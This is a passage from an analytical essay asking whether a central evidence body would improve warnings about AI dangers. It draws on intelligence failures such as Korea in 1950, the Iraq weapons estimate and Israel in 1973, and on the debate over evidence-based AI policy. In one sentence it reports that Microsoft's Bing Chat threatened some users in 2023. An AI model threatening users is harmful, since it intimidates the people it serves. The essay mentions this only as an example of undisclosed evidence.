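With the original figures, a longer chain of ten reviewers would pass only 11% of true warnings. That is a reason for concern about any body whose text needs everyone's consent, though real reviewers usually negotiate over wording and seldom block a whole warning.

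Sah and Stiglitz also considered designs between the two extremes, namely committees that decide by majority and several separate chains working side by side. The table applies their formulas to the reviewers in the first example.

| Design | Reviewers | True warnings passed | False warnings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Two in series | 2 | 64% | 9% |
| Two in parallel | 2 | 96% | 51% |
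| Majority of three | 3 | 90% | 22% |
| Two separate chains of two | 4 | 87% | 17% |
| Three separate chains of two | 6 | 95% | 25% |

Three reviewers deciding by majority vote miss fewer true warnings and raise fewer false alarms than a single reviewer. Three separate chains of two reviewers catch nearly as many true warnings as two reviewers in parallel, with about half the false alarms. Sah and Stiglitz showed that an organisation could reach perfect screening by combining enough chains in this way, but that cost prevents it. Even three chains would need six competent reviewers for every warning about AI, which would be a lot to ask of most governments.

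The model assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which limits what it can show about a central evidence body. If the second reviewer instead follows the first, both designs pass 80% of true warnings and 30% of false ones, so paying a second reviewer brings no benefit.

The reviewers in the model also share only their verdicts, whereas a fusion centre is meant to let analysts see the evidence itself. By the method used earlier for pooling reports, if two reviewers of this quality combined their full scores and set their threshold to pass the same 9% of false warnings as series review, they would pass about 72% of true ones instead of 64%. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a body that signs off other people's conclusions, and weaker against one that can examine the underlying tests.

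### Several rival centres

Posner wanted several agencies to look at the same information and reach their own conclusions, with a coordinator to make sure they exchanged results. He saw this duplication as a safety measure. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, similarly wrote in *Outside View* that overlapping responsibilities leave fewer single points of failure.

Sah compared having several centres to dividing savings among several investment managers, some better than others. The average return stays the same, but one bad manager can no longer lose everything. If a single centre has a one in five chance of missing some new danger, three independent centres would all miss it less than 1% of the time. In an unpredictable field, nobody knows in advance which skills will matter, and several centres are more likely to have them than one.

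The AI field already has a small amount of rival analysis. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it raised a doubt about the company's early warning threshold that a joint report might easily have left out.

One reply is that competing assessments let officials pick the answer they like. Pillar accused the Bush administration of "cherry-picking" intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* considered his best evidence to be a line in the president's 2003 State of the Union speech about Iraqi interest in African uranium. American intelligence doubted the report but the British stood by it, so a speechwriter could use the more helpful view. The article said this might have been an isolated case, and a single service can also produce a convenient answer. But a government that wants to do nothing about AI would find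 it easier to choose the calmest of four assessments than to reject the only one.

Another objection is that keeping several separate bodies takes more money and people. President Eisenhower complained at a meeting in January 1961 that he did not see why four intelligence services should all try to find out where Soviet submarines were made. A system with many agencies can also have few independent views. Zelikow, who reprinted the exchange, estimates very roughly that at least 85% of the American intelligence effort during the Cold War went on questions that mattered to the Defense Department.

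Rival centres that each issue their own warnings lose the benefit of pooling their evidence. Posner's coordinator is meant to recover some of that benefit, but a coordinator who receives everybody's evidence and tells the president what the disagreements amount to already does much of what a central body does. Posner's plan would still keep separate staffs under the coordinator, with the right to reach the president in their own words.

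### The objections to an "IPCC for AI"

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, opposed a central body for AI soon after Eric Schmidt and his co-signatories proposed one in October 2023. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, the economist James Broughel called the plan "a historic mistake". He said that bodies like the climate panel encourage groupthink and press scientists to conform to "artificial consensuses", which sidelines sceptics. He also accused the climate panel of stressing risks and playing down uncertainty and good news.

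An opinion article at Fox News also criticized how the climate panel chooses its authors, how narrow a range of scientists it includes, and how governments shape its final text. It argued that China and the European Union were unlikely to judge American AI companies fairly, because China is racing the United States and the EU has fined American technology firms billions of dollars. Its last objection was the knowledge problem, the idea that no small group can take in everything that engineers, users and entrepreneurs collectively know.

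The knowledge problem is a good argument against letting a committee run an industry, but a weaker one against the panel that Suleyman and colleagues described, which would have found facts but had no regulatory role. The panel would still have some influence, because it would choose which abilities to measure and which milestones to watch for, and governments would tend to worry about whatever it measured. The doubt about rival states is harder to answer, because a company has good reason to withhold its secrets from a body that includes its competitors' governments.

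Posner feared that true warnings would be lost on their way up, while Broughel feared that false ones would get through with the authority of science behind them. Herding could produce either result, because a group can settle on too much alarm as well as too little. Stricter review would cut false alarms but lose more true warnings, and rival centres with their own line to ministers would let more of both through. To address both criticisms, a government would need better reviewers or better evidence, because rearranging the same reviewers mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

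The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a different kind of plurality, with several assessments of AI that complement one another instead of competing. It argued that no single effort could satisfy everyone. Including more countries brings political support but slows the work, and requiring peer-reviewed research brings rigour but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. It suggested that the UN produce periodic scientific reports with member states closely involved, while other groups worked alongside it. Because each report would have its own purpose, ministers would less often have to choose between rival answers to the same question. But a minister who wanted an urgent warning would depend on whichever body was quick enough to give one.

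## The case that missing evidence is not the main obstacle

Some people think most warnings fail because the official in charge has already heard about the danger but doesn't believe it, is busy with something else, or has a policy that depends on there being no danger. If so, a better way of gathering evidence would change very little. Supporters and critics of central bodies, by contrast, both assume that a minister who gets a good warning in time will probably act on it.

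### Betts and the limits of reform

The American political scientist Richard Betts gave this view its best-known form in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He thought that the leaders who received warnings had made most of the crucial mistakes, while analysts had made them only occasionally and the people who collect raw information had seldom made them. "Intelligence failure is political and psychological more often than organizational," he wrote (quoted in Kitchens, *Crisis and Intelligence*). Leaders notice what their policies lead them to expect, and they have little time to reconsider. Even as a junior staff member of the National Security Council, which advises the president, Betts never had time to read every analysis relevant to his work.

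Kitchens applied the argument to the fall of the Shah of Iran, an American ally, in January 1979. In 1975 the intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that his regime was rigid and fragile, and would probably collapse under sustained pressure. Violent protests broke out in 1977 and grew in 1978, but top officials did not turn their full attention to Iran until that October, when few options remained. They were busy with Soviet arms talks and peace talks between Egypt and Israel, and were sure the Shah would survive. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives found that this confidence had made officials less interested in analysis of his position. It also found that the agencies had collected too little, especially about the religious opposition, though Kitchens thought this not entirely fair. Iran therefore supports Betts only in part, because officials neglected the general warning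 they had, but nobody had a precise one to give them.

Betts also argued that each cure for intelligence failure tends to create a new problem. Trujillo (2012) reviews his examples in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*. If analysts always report the worst case, every threat looks equally serious and leaders stop reacting. If several advocates each argue a different position, leaders can cherry-pick, as they can with rival centres. If one person is assigned to argue against the consensus, colleagues may ignore the objections as part of the job. Merging agencies doesn't end their rivalry for long, and most reforms fade unless the people at the top find them useful.

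One of Betts's best examples is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Officials had dismissed signs of an attack because finished intelligence assessments had played down the chance of war. But a Senate committee blamed part of the failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 on leaders doing the opposite, following the latest raw reports and neglecting finished analysis. A central evidence body produces finished analysis, so it protects against the Cyprus mistake but makes the 1973 mistake more likely.

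After the war, reformers proposed six changes to Israeli intelligence, including a central evaluation unit and a special adviser to the prime minister. Betts noted that the United States had set up its own version of all six and had also failed to foresee the war.

Betts's claim that leaders are "more often" to blame is hard to check. If a warning leads an attacker to call off an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm, so nobody can count how often warnings work. He still expected reform to improve intelligence a little, but worried that people who expected more would become overconfident.

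### Specific warnings and receptive officials

Most studies of surprise attacks look at disasters. Erik Dahl, who was a US Navy intelligence officer for 21 years before he became an academic, also studied attacks that failed. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the Americans knew Japan's plans and surprised its fleet. It compares the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa with a 1993 plot against New York that the authorities stopped. Dahl then examines 9/11 and tests his conclusions on nine other military surprises, from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

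Dahl concluded that officials prevent an attack when they have a precise tactical warning and enough receptivity, the readiness to believe a warning and act on it. He thought both were lacking before Pearl Harbor, which contradicts Wohlstetter's view that Washington had plenty of signals.

In an interview with the Turkish journal İÇAD (*Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl*, 2024), Dahl said that investigators find earlier warnings after almost every major failure, but that these are usually broad, long-term and too general to prevent an attack. The months before 9/11 fit this description. According to Trujillo, Presidents Clinton and Bush both understood that Osama bin Laden was a serious threat, and Bush's daily briefing on 6 August 2001 covered bin Laden's wish to strike inside the United States. On 4 September, Bush's cabinet officials met to consider a draft policy on al Qaeda. Trujillo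 concludes that the failure was one of policy. Dahl's theory suggests instead that nobody had told Bush anything specific enough to act on. Betts later came close to Dahl's view of this case. According to *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic's 2007 review of a book by Betts, Betts thought the main intelligence failure before 9/11 was the lack of unambiguous information.

So Dahl only partly agrees that missing evidence is not the obstacle. He thinks evidence is often missing, but usually because nobody has collected it, so a central office could not find it by rereading its files.

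Israel's experience on 7 October 2023 suggests that a specific warning isn't always enough. Dahl cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan well beforehand and that leaders did not believe it. It is also hard to make officials receptive in advance. The American commanders who believed the warning before Midway had just lived through Pearl Harbor, and the officials who stopped the New York plot had just seen the first bombing of the World Trade Center. If officials become receptive mainly after a disaster, Dahl's advice will be hardest to follow for a danger that has not yet caused one.

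Reviewers found other weaknesses in Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. ASPJ's reviewer called the treatment of the nine extra cases cursory and too American, and doubted that the United States could have stopped the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, however receptive American leaders were. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer pointed out that Dahl's two groups of officials had different jobs. Military commanders are used to acting on uncertain information, while police officers often set it aside because they are building a case for a court. An AI regulator who expects a company to sue may behave more like the police than like military commanders.

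Dahl (2011) also compiled a larger set of cases in *The Plots that Failed*, using press reports, government statements and court records to list 176 failed plots against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. He included plots that nobody carried out and attacks that neither killed a target nor did serious damage. Police, intelligence or security officials stopped 128 of the plots, 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and the reason for the other 24 was unclear. The table shows what helped officials stop the 128, and some plots appear in more than one row.

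| What helped officials stop the plot | Plots inside the US (89) | Plots overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, e-mails or internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| Questioning of prisoners | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

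For plots inside the United States, ordinary tips and informants mattered far more than analysis of scattered clues. But Dahl acknowledged that he had studied only failed plots. If informants were also present in three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded, their presence in 74% of the foiled domestic plots would not be evidence that they help. His sources probably also overstate the role of informants, because informants' work comes out at trials while interceptions often stay secret.

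Some of his examples also involved more sharing than his conclusion suggests. In January 2006, a New Jersey shop assistant was copying a video onto a disc when he saw men in it firing what looked like automatic rifles. He told his managers and called the local police. The police sent a copy to state security officials, who sent it to the FBI. The bureau placed two informants among the men and watched them for 15 months before arresting them for planning to attack the Fort Dix army base. The shop assistant's tip was useful only because local and state officials passed it on.

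In AI, the closest equivalent of that shop assistant is an employee, a user or an outside tester who has seen a particular model do something dangerous. A government that followed Dahl would spend less on surveys of the whole field and more on hearing from such people. But with some dangers, there may be very little time between a specific warning and the harm, which is part of the evidence dilemma that Bengio's report describes.

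### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures. Newsom wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

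Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence, but argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government which demands too much of it before acting will systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

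They also argue that industries facing regulation have often called for more research to delay it. To illustrate, they printed a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco next to the 2024 letter about the California bill, without saying which was which. The likeness is striking but proves less than it seems to, because an honest sceptic would use many of the same words as a lobbyist. The evidence also differed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer, while the evidence for AI catastrophes was still thin in 2024.

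Their stronger argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules, which cover how developers go about their work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Without them, some evidence may never exist, since lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later quote in court.

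They therefore think a government should set reporting duties now. Their 15 goals include registering the most capable models, having outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Developers would also give regulators full versions of documents published with redactions, so a regulator might have been able to read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. By their count in February 2025, Britain had met one of the 15 goals, by creating its testing institute, while the European Union had at least partly met all but one. They answer the objection that the duties would be a burden by noting that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things. That answer is weaker for smaller companies that a badly drawn threshold includes by accident.

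One article Casper and colleagues criticized was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published in 2024. Bommasani's group wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Their four milestones were to classify the risks, study how much danger AI adds to what already exists, classify the possible policies, and draw up a blueprint matching policies to conditions that might arise. Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", and objected that five of the authors had industry ties which the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The ties are a reason to read it carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

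In 2025 the same 17 researchers published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* with three others, including Cuéllar, who had signed the 2023 proposal for an international panel. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. This brings them close to Casper and colleagues on reporting duties, but the two groups still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both papers and proposes a leading role for the field's main research conference.

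Bommasani's group would have a government fund better assessment and decide in advance which findings would lead it to act. This would partly answer Betts, because a government that has promised to act has less room to explain a warning away. For example, it could promise to block the release of any model that testers found would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. But somebody must still judge whether a model has met the condition, and METR and Anthropic viewed Anthropic's early warning threshold somewhat differently.

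Bommasani and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and knew the same evidence, but they disagreed about what a government should do with it.

### Which warning to believe

A minister who is ready to listen still has to choose among warnings. Betts repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who retired in 1950 after 47 years. Worried colleagues had predicted war every year, and he had denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. A minister who had believed the colleagues would have been ready for both world wars but would have prepared needlessly in most other years.

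False alarms also reduce trust, which makes people less receptive to later warnings. Israel's military command considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had wrongly expected an attack in May, so he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. A central body can help because its alarms should be right more often, as in the earlier example of the nine testers.

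In 1978, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought the Shah of Iran's power rested on his army and security services, while the State Department's analysts gave more weight to popular support and the economy. The disagreement stalled a joint estimate, analysts turned to more urgent work, and nobody finished the estimate. Through a working central process, the president could at least have learned what the agencies disagreed about.

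Someone also has to deliver the warning. Proctor (2024) treats "explicit warning" as a separate task from watching for threats, and defines it as communicating persuasively with the people who have the authority to act. Dahl wants intelligence officers to push back when leaders miss the importance of what they hear, and Betts wrote of "grabbing the lapels" of the policymaker. Dahl thinks this works best when the two sides already know each other, as American commanders and intelligence officers often do from training together. A national office can build such relationships much more easily than an international panel that publishes one report for every government. The letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute to the prime minister is closer to what Dahl and Betts had in mind than such a report.

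According to Trujillo, Betts's ideal remedy was a director of intelligence who was both a professional analyst and a talented politician, and who could explain to the president why the agencies disagreed and argue for unusual views. This would work only if the president was interested enough to make time for the briefings.

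## Did central intelligence see more? The United States from 1947 to 2002

The director Betts wished for would have been the Director of Central Intelligence, a post that lasted until the reform of 2004. Two of the post's worst moments, Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 2002, are good tests of whether people at the centre notice what separate agencies miss.

### What the Director could ask for

When the Pearl Harbor committee recommended integration in July 1946, Truman's Central Intelligence Group was six months old and depended on the State, War and Navy departments for staff and money. The National Security Act of 1947 replaced it with the Central Intelligence Agency, which had its own legal standing. The act also gave the agency a duty that nobody had held in 1941, to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence and get it to the people who needed it.

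The Director's rights over other people's secrets were much weaker. He could inspect the departments' intelligence only as far as the National Security Council recommended and the president approved. The council included the secretaries of State, Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, so the departments that held the secrets helped decide how many he saw. He had to request FBI intelligence in writing. The agency had no power of subpoena, so in practice the Director could press departments for their intelligence or complain to the president, but could not force them to share it. Every department could also go on collecting and evaluating intelligence for itself.

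The director of central intelligence did not control most of the money either. According to Zelikow, the Defense Department ran about half of the intelligence budget outright in the decades before 2001 and carried out much of the rest. Zelikow calls the CIA of the late 1940s "a shell" that mainly collated reports from the State Department and the military.

### Korea in 1950

Patton (2002), who worked at the CIA as an analyst, recalled in *A Personal Perspective* that intercepted messages went to a single unit of the agency. The unit's staff could show them to colleagues with the right clearance, but those colleagues could not mention them in anything they published. The agency's own spies seldom answered questions about where a report came from, and access to military information was "always uncertain". Below the level of the agency heads, the only regular forum was a Watch Committee that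 met about once a month. Three years after Congress acted on the lesson of Pearl Harbor, some of the old barriers to sharing intelligence existed again inside the CIA.

Its analysts nevertheless saw North Korea preparing for war. Rose (2001) went through the agency's reports one by one in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*. In October 1948 analysts called an attack on the South "possible" as early as 1949. In June 1950 they described North Korea moving civilians away from the border, reserving transport for the army and bringing up tanks. On 20 June, five days before the invasion, a report to Truman and his secretaries of state and defense concluded that the North could invade at any time.

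CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* is too generous in presenting this as a success of strategic warning that lacked only the tactical part, because the analysts had also explained why an invasion was unlikely. A paper of 19 June described North Korea as a Soviet satellite that "exercises no independent initiative". It argued that the North would need Soviet or Chinese help to destroy the South's government, and that Moscow would not give this help because it did not want a general war. The State Department and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy and Air Force agreed. The premise was half right. Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, had gone to Moscow to discuss his plans, but Stalin approved them. All five offices had relied on the same assumption about Stalin, so their agreement was little more evidence than one office's opinion.

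The evidence about China was stronger, and the mistake was worse. By late August American intelligence in Tokyo estimated that China had 246,000 regular soldiers in Manchuria, near the Korean border. China sent warnings through Indian, British and Dutch diplomats. On 8 September the CIA advised that China could easily intervene, and that its complaints about American air attacks might be preparation for an imminent move. But the agency said there was no direct evidence of China's intentions. On 12 October it judged full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union wanted a global war. Chinese Communist Party leaders had decided to intervene a week earlier.

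The CIA kept that view after the Chinese had arrived. On 15 October a CIA-led South Korean force reported Chinese troops crossing the border. By 20 October the CIA's analysts accepted that some were in Korea but had concluded that they were there to guard hydroelectric plants. At the end of the month General Charles Willoughby, intelligence chief to the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, flew in from Tokyo, questioned 16 Chinese prisoners and declared them stragglers. In early November the Americans intercepted an order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army analysts thought enough for 30 divisions. On 24 November, the day the Chinese offensive began, a joint estimate found that China could launch a large offensive but showed no sign of planning one.

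Rose blames the belief that Moscow decided everything, and says the anti-communist accusations of the time silenced scholars who knew China. Patton, who could not remember seeing several of the reports Rose lists, objected that Rose treats them as if everyone in the agency had read them. They may both be right, but about different mistakes. Secrecy between offices explains why an analyst might not have known about the maps, but not why people who knew about the prisoners and the massed troops dismissed them.

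Korea therefore supports Betts more than either side of the argument about central bodies. Truman had much of the evidence but no adviser who believed it. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* goes further and blames a policymaker who wanted intelligence to support what he already thought. Critics of extra layers also have a point, since interrogators at the front recognised a Chinese army before headquarters did. Supporters of central bodies can fairly reply that the CIA of 1950 was too weak to show what a strong central body would have seen.

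If Patton's memory is right, the weekly Situation Summary that Truman requested in July gave better warning than the agency's formal reports, which discounted the danger that the war might widen. Ten analysts with access to most of the intercepts wrote it, listing signs of a wider war but offering few conclusions. They made three copies, and Truman ordered a wider circulation in early 1951. The comparison rests on Patton's recollection alone, because Rose did not discuss the summaries, and Patton had not seen a copy for fifty years.

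Walter Bedell Smith, who became Director in October 1950, concluded that the CIA needed reorganising. A review led by Allen Dulles had complained in 1949 that the agency was not producing authoritative joint judgements. Smith broke up the office that had written its reports and set up a Board of National Estimates, a small group of senior people whose only job was to agree the most important assessments with the other agencies. The better procedure did not immediately correct the mistaken assumption about Moscow, which was still in the estimate of 24 November, one of the first under the new system.

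### How the agencies write an estimate

The board produced National Intelligence Estimates by a procedure that has changed little since. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the procedure in detail.

An official, a member of Congress or a military commander asks for an estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which later replaced the board, draws up terms of reference that list the questions to answer. An analyst from any agency, a member of the council's staff or an outside expert then writes a draft. Specialists in each agency send comments, and their representatives meet to argue over the text. They aim for a joint judgement "without unnecessary hedging or ambiguity". An agency that fails to persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote. Colleagues elsewhere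 in the intelligence services and a panel of outside experts usually read the result, and the estimate includes a summary of the outside experts' views. The heads of the agencies then approve it, typically on the day they receive it.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board from 1952 to 1967, explained that an estimate belonged to the Director. The agency heads could argue with him but "could not outvote him", and he could not make them agree. This arrangement partly avoids the problem of review in series, because nobody can stop an estimate by refusing to sign it, and the president receives the minority's view along with the majority's, though only in a footnote.

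The time needed to produce an estimate varies widely. During the Suez crisis of 1956, officials drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about 30 minutes, and the agency heads cleared it within hours. Guidelines from 1994 allow two to three weeks for a "fast track" estimate, though the officers in charge told the committee that they would ideally have about three months.

### The aluminium tubes

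In September 2002, Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, but the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes. Over nine days, four senators asked for one. The Director, George Tenet, had ordered the work by 12 September. The first draft went out on 23 September, analysts from all the agencies met on the 25th, and the agency heads approved the text on 1 October. The drafters took much of their language from older papers. They did not consult the outside experts, whom the council's vice chairman expected to be no more than "an amen chorus".

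The most important dispute was over aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a very strong alloy, and later obtained samples from a seized shipment. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, which holds most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought them badly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets. The Army's experts on conventional weapons thought them a poor choice for rockets. Each group of specialists therefore doubted the use it knew best, and the CIA cited the Army's opinion in support of its own.

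The WMD Commission, whose inquiry President Bush had ordered, reported in its 2005 *Case Study* that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA thought the rockets were probably a cover story. The commissioners objected that this theory "almost could not be disproved", because analysts counted even contradictory facts in its favour.

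The estimate reported that "most agencies" saw the tubes as compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. That majority consisted of the CIA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect intercepts and satellite images but do not weigh all kinds of evidence together. The four agencies that do were evenly split, with the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreeing with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

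On the larger question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, State was the only agency to dissent. The Energy Department agreed with the majority, but for other reasons, including Iraqi purchases of magnets and machinery, activity at suspect sites, the regrouping of scientists, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. No other agency gave the African reports much weight. State called them "highly dubious", and the main one turned out to depend on forged documents. Agencies in the majority therefore rejected one another's best evidence, and a reader who only counted them would have thought the case stronger than it was. The two departments' dissents on the tubes were not fully independent either, because State had largely accepted Energy's technical judgement.

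### What happened to the dissents

The estimate ran to more than 90 pages. In the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the summary at the front, Energy's objection to the tubes is one bracketed sentence. State's longer objection is in a separate passage at the end of the summary, with more in an annex on page 84 of the estimate. Air Force intelligence, which knew most about drones, doubted that Iraq was developing them mainly to spread germs or chemicals, and this view appears as one item in a list. A State analyst told the Senate committee that many people read only the key judgments.

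President Bush received an even shorter version. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reported that Tenet handed him a one-page President's Summary in early October and that Bush read it in Tenet's presence. According to the summary, most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment, but State and Energy believed they "more likely are intended for conventional weapons uses". Waas relied on records and unnamed officials because the White House refused to release the page. The WMD Commission, which had seen it, confirms that it also included State's view that the evidence showed "at most" a limited nuclear effort.

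On 7 October Bush cited the tubes in a speech as evidence of a nuclear programme and did not mention the disagreement. The following July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that nobody had told the president of any doubts about the estimate. If Waas is right, the dissent reached the top of the government intact but made no visible difference.

On 4 October the CIA released a paper that Congress and the public could read. It was many times longer than the president's page but left out far more of the disagreement. The table shows how it differed from the classified text, based on comparisons that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the Carnegie Endowment made in 2004.

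| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Names Energy and State as disagreeing and gives State's reasons | "Some" specialists disagree; no agency named |
| Nuclear programme | Includes State's alternative view | Alternative view missing |
| Drones | Air Force doubts that spreading germs or chemicals is their main purpose | "Most analysts" think they probably are for spreading germs; Air Force view missing |
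| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Biological programme | "We judge" that it is active and mostly larger than before 1991 | The same claim as a plain fact |
| Germ attack on the United States | Likely only if the regime feared for its survival, or for revenge | Possible; no such conditions beside the claim |
| Confidence levels | Listed for the main judgements | Missing |

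The Senate committee concluded that the public paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments, though nobody told it they had meant to mislead. The paper began in May 2002 as a separate document for the White House, and staff later pasted in the estimate's key judgments. The officer in charge had asked his drafters to avoid "we" because he did not know which body would sign the paper, and he assumed readers would recognise a "key judgment" as an opinion. But without "we judge", many of the opinions became statements of fact. The staff also left out the names of the dissenting agencies because they feared showing Iraq which cover story Americans would believe.

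Here filtering made the published warning stronger, whereas Posner feared that it would weaken warnings. A central body for AI that read companies' secret test results would face a similar problem whenever it published. It could not explain all its evidence, and it might have to remove the doubts of a company's own engineers.

### What the inquiries found in Iraq

American forces found no stockpiles. The WMD Commission wrote that the main assessments of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its drones "were all wrong", and that the agencies had been right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles. The team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were meant for rockets.

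The agencies' earlier errors help to explain this one. In November 1990 analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. After 9/11 they were criticized for failing to connect the dots, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought had probably reinforced their bias. In signal detection terms, two missed dangers had lowered the agencies' threshold for alarm, and a false alarm followed. The analysts also had no human source reporting from inside Iraq on its weapons after United Nations inspectors left in 1998.

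The committee placed some of the blame on the centre itself. It found that the CIA had "abused its unique position" by keeping information from other agencies and controlling what senior officials saw. Agency staff tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. One of them explained, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." Tenet told the committee he did not know of the dispute until September 2002, although the agencies had been arguing since spring 2001. According to the commission, CIA papers for senior officials mentioned that others disagreed but put the agency's own view first. CIA analysts also wrote the president's daily briefing and could leave out other agencies' views.

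A similar failure affected the claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. Nearly all the evidence came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The CIA did not tell most analysts outside the agency about doubts over the sources. More serious doubts arose after the estimate, but they did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the claim to the United Nations. The commissioners noted that daily reports on one subject can look like accumulating proof "even when the reports all come from the same source". Pooling reports requires checking where they came from, and putting the CIA in charge of everyone's reports had not ensured that this was done.

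Both inquiries found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Pillar's charge of cherry-picking is consistent with this finding because it concerns how officials used the intelligence afterwards. The committee also doubted that haste was to blame. Several analysts said that more time would have let them restore some missing caveats but would not have changed their conclusions.

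Iraq is the best American case for critics of central bodies. The people who understood the tubes worked in a separate department, and the centre used its position to keep its own theory ahead of theirs. But writing a joint estimate brought the dispute to the Director's attention, and then to the president's, in three weeks, after it had gone on at lower levels for about 18 months. A single agency writing its own estimate might have left out the dissent.

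The right to dissent was little help on chemical and biological weapons, because hardly anyone in the agencies doubted that Iraq had them. Managers did not use the "red teams" and "devil's advocates" that exist to challenge such agreement. The most useful correction came from international inspectors, who returned to Iraq in late 2002, examined the evidence there and concluded that the tubes were for rockets, but CIA analysts suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

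### Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, held an even stronger position, as the only body that produced national assessments. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, collected secrets but had no research department to interpret them, and the Foreign Ministry's research department was too small to compete.

Aman's analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". When Egyptian troops massed at the Suez Canal in the autumn, Aman took the movements for an exercise. In the first days of October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass his papers to headquarters.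 On 5 October Aman described the Egyptian deployment in detail but still rated war improbable. That night an Egyptian informant correctly told the head of the Mossad that war would begin the next day.

The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission recommended removing Aman's head, Eli Zeira, and ending the directorate's monopoly. It also recommended creating a research unit in the Mossad, making the Foreign Ministry's research unit stronger and more independent, and giving the prime minister a personal intelligence adviser who could weigh the different opinions.

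The Agranat commission contradicted the American committee of 1946 less than it seems to. It wanted more than one group to interpret the evidence, and an adviser who would hear them all, but it did not want to scatter the evidence again. This supports Posner's case for rival centres, though the Iraq case in 2002 showed a limit. The United States by then had what the commission had wanted for Israel, and separate analysts in the State and Energy departments were right about the tubes, but this did not change the outcome.

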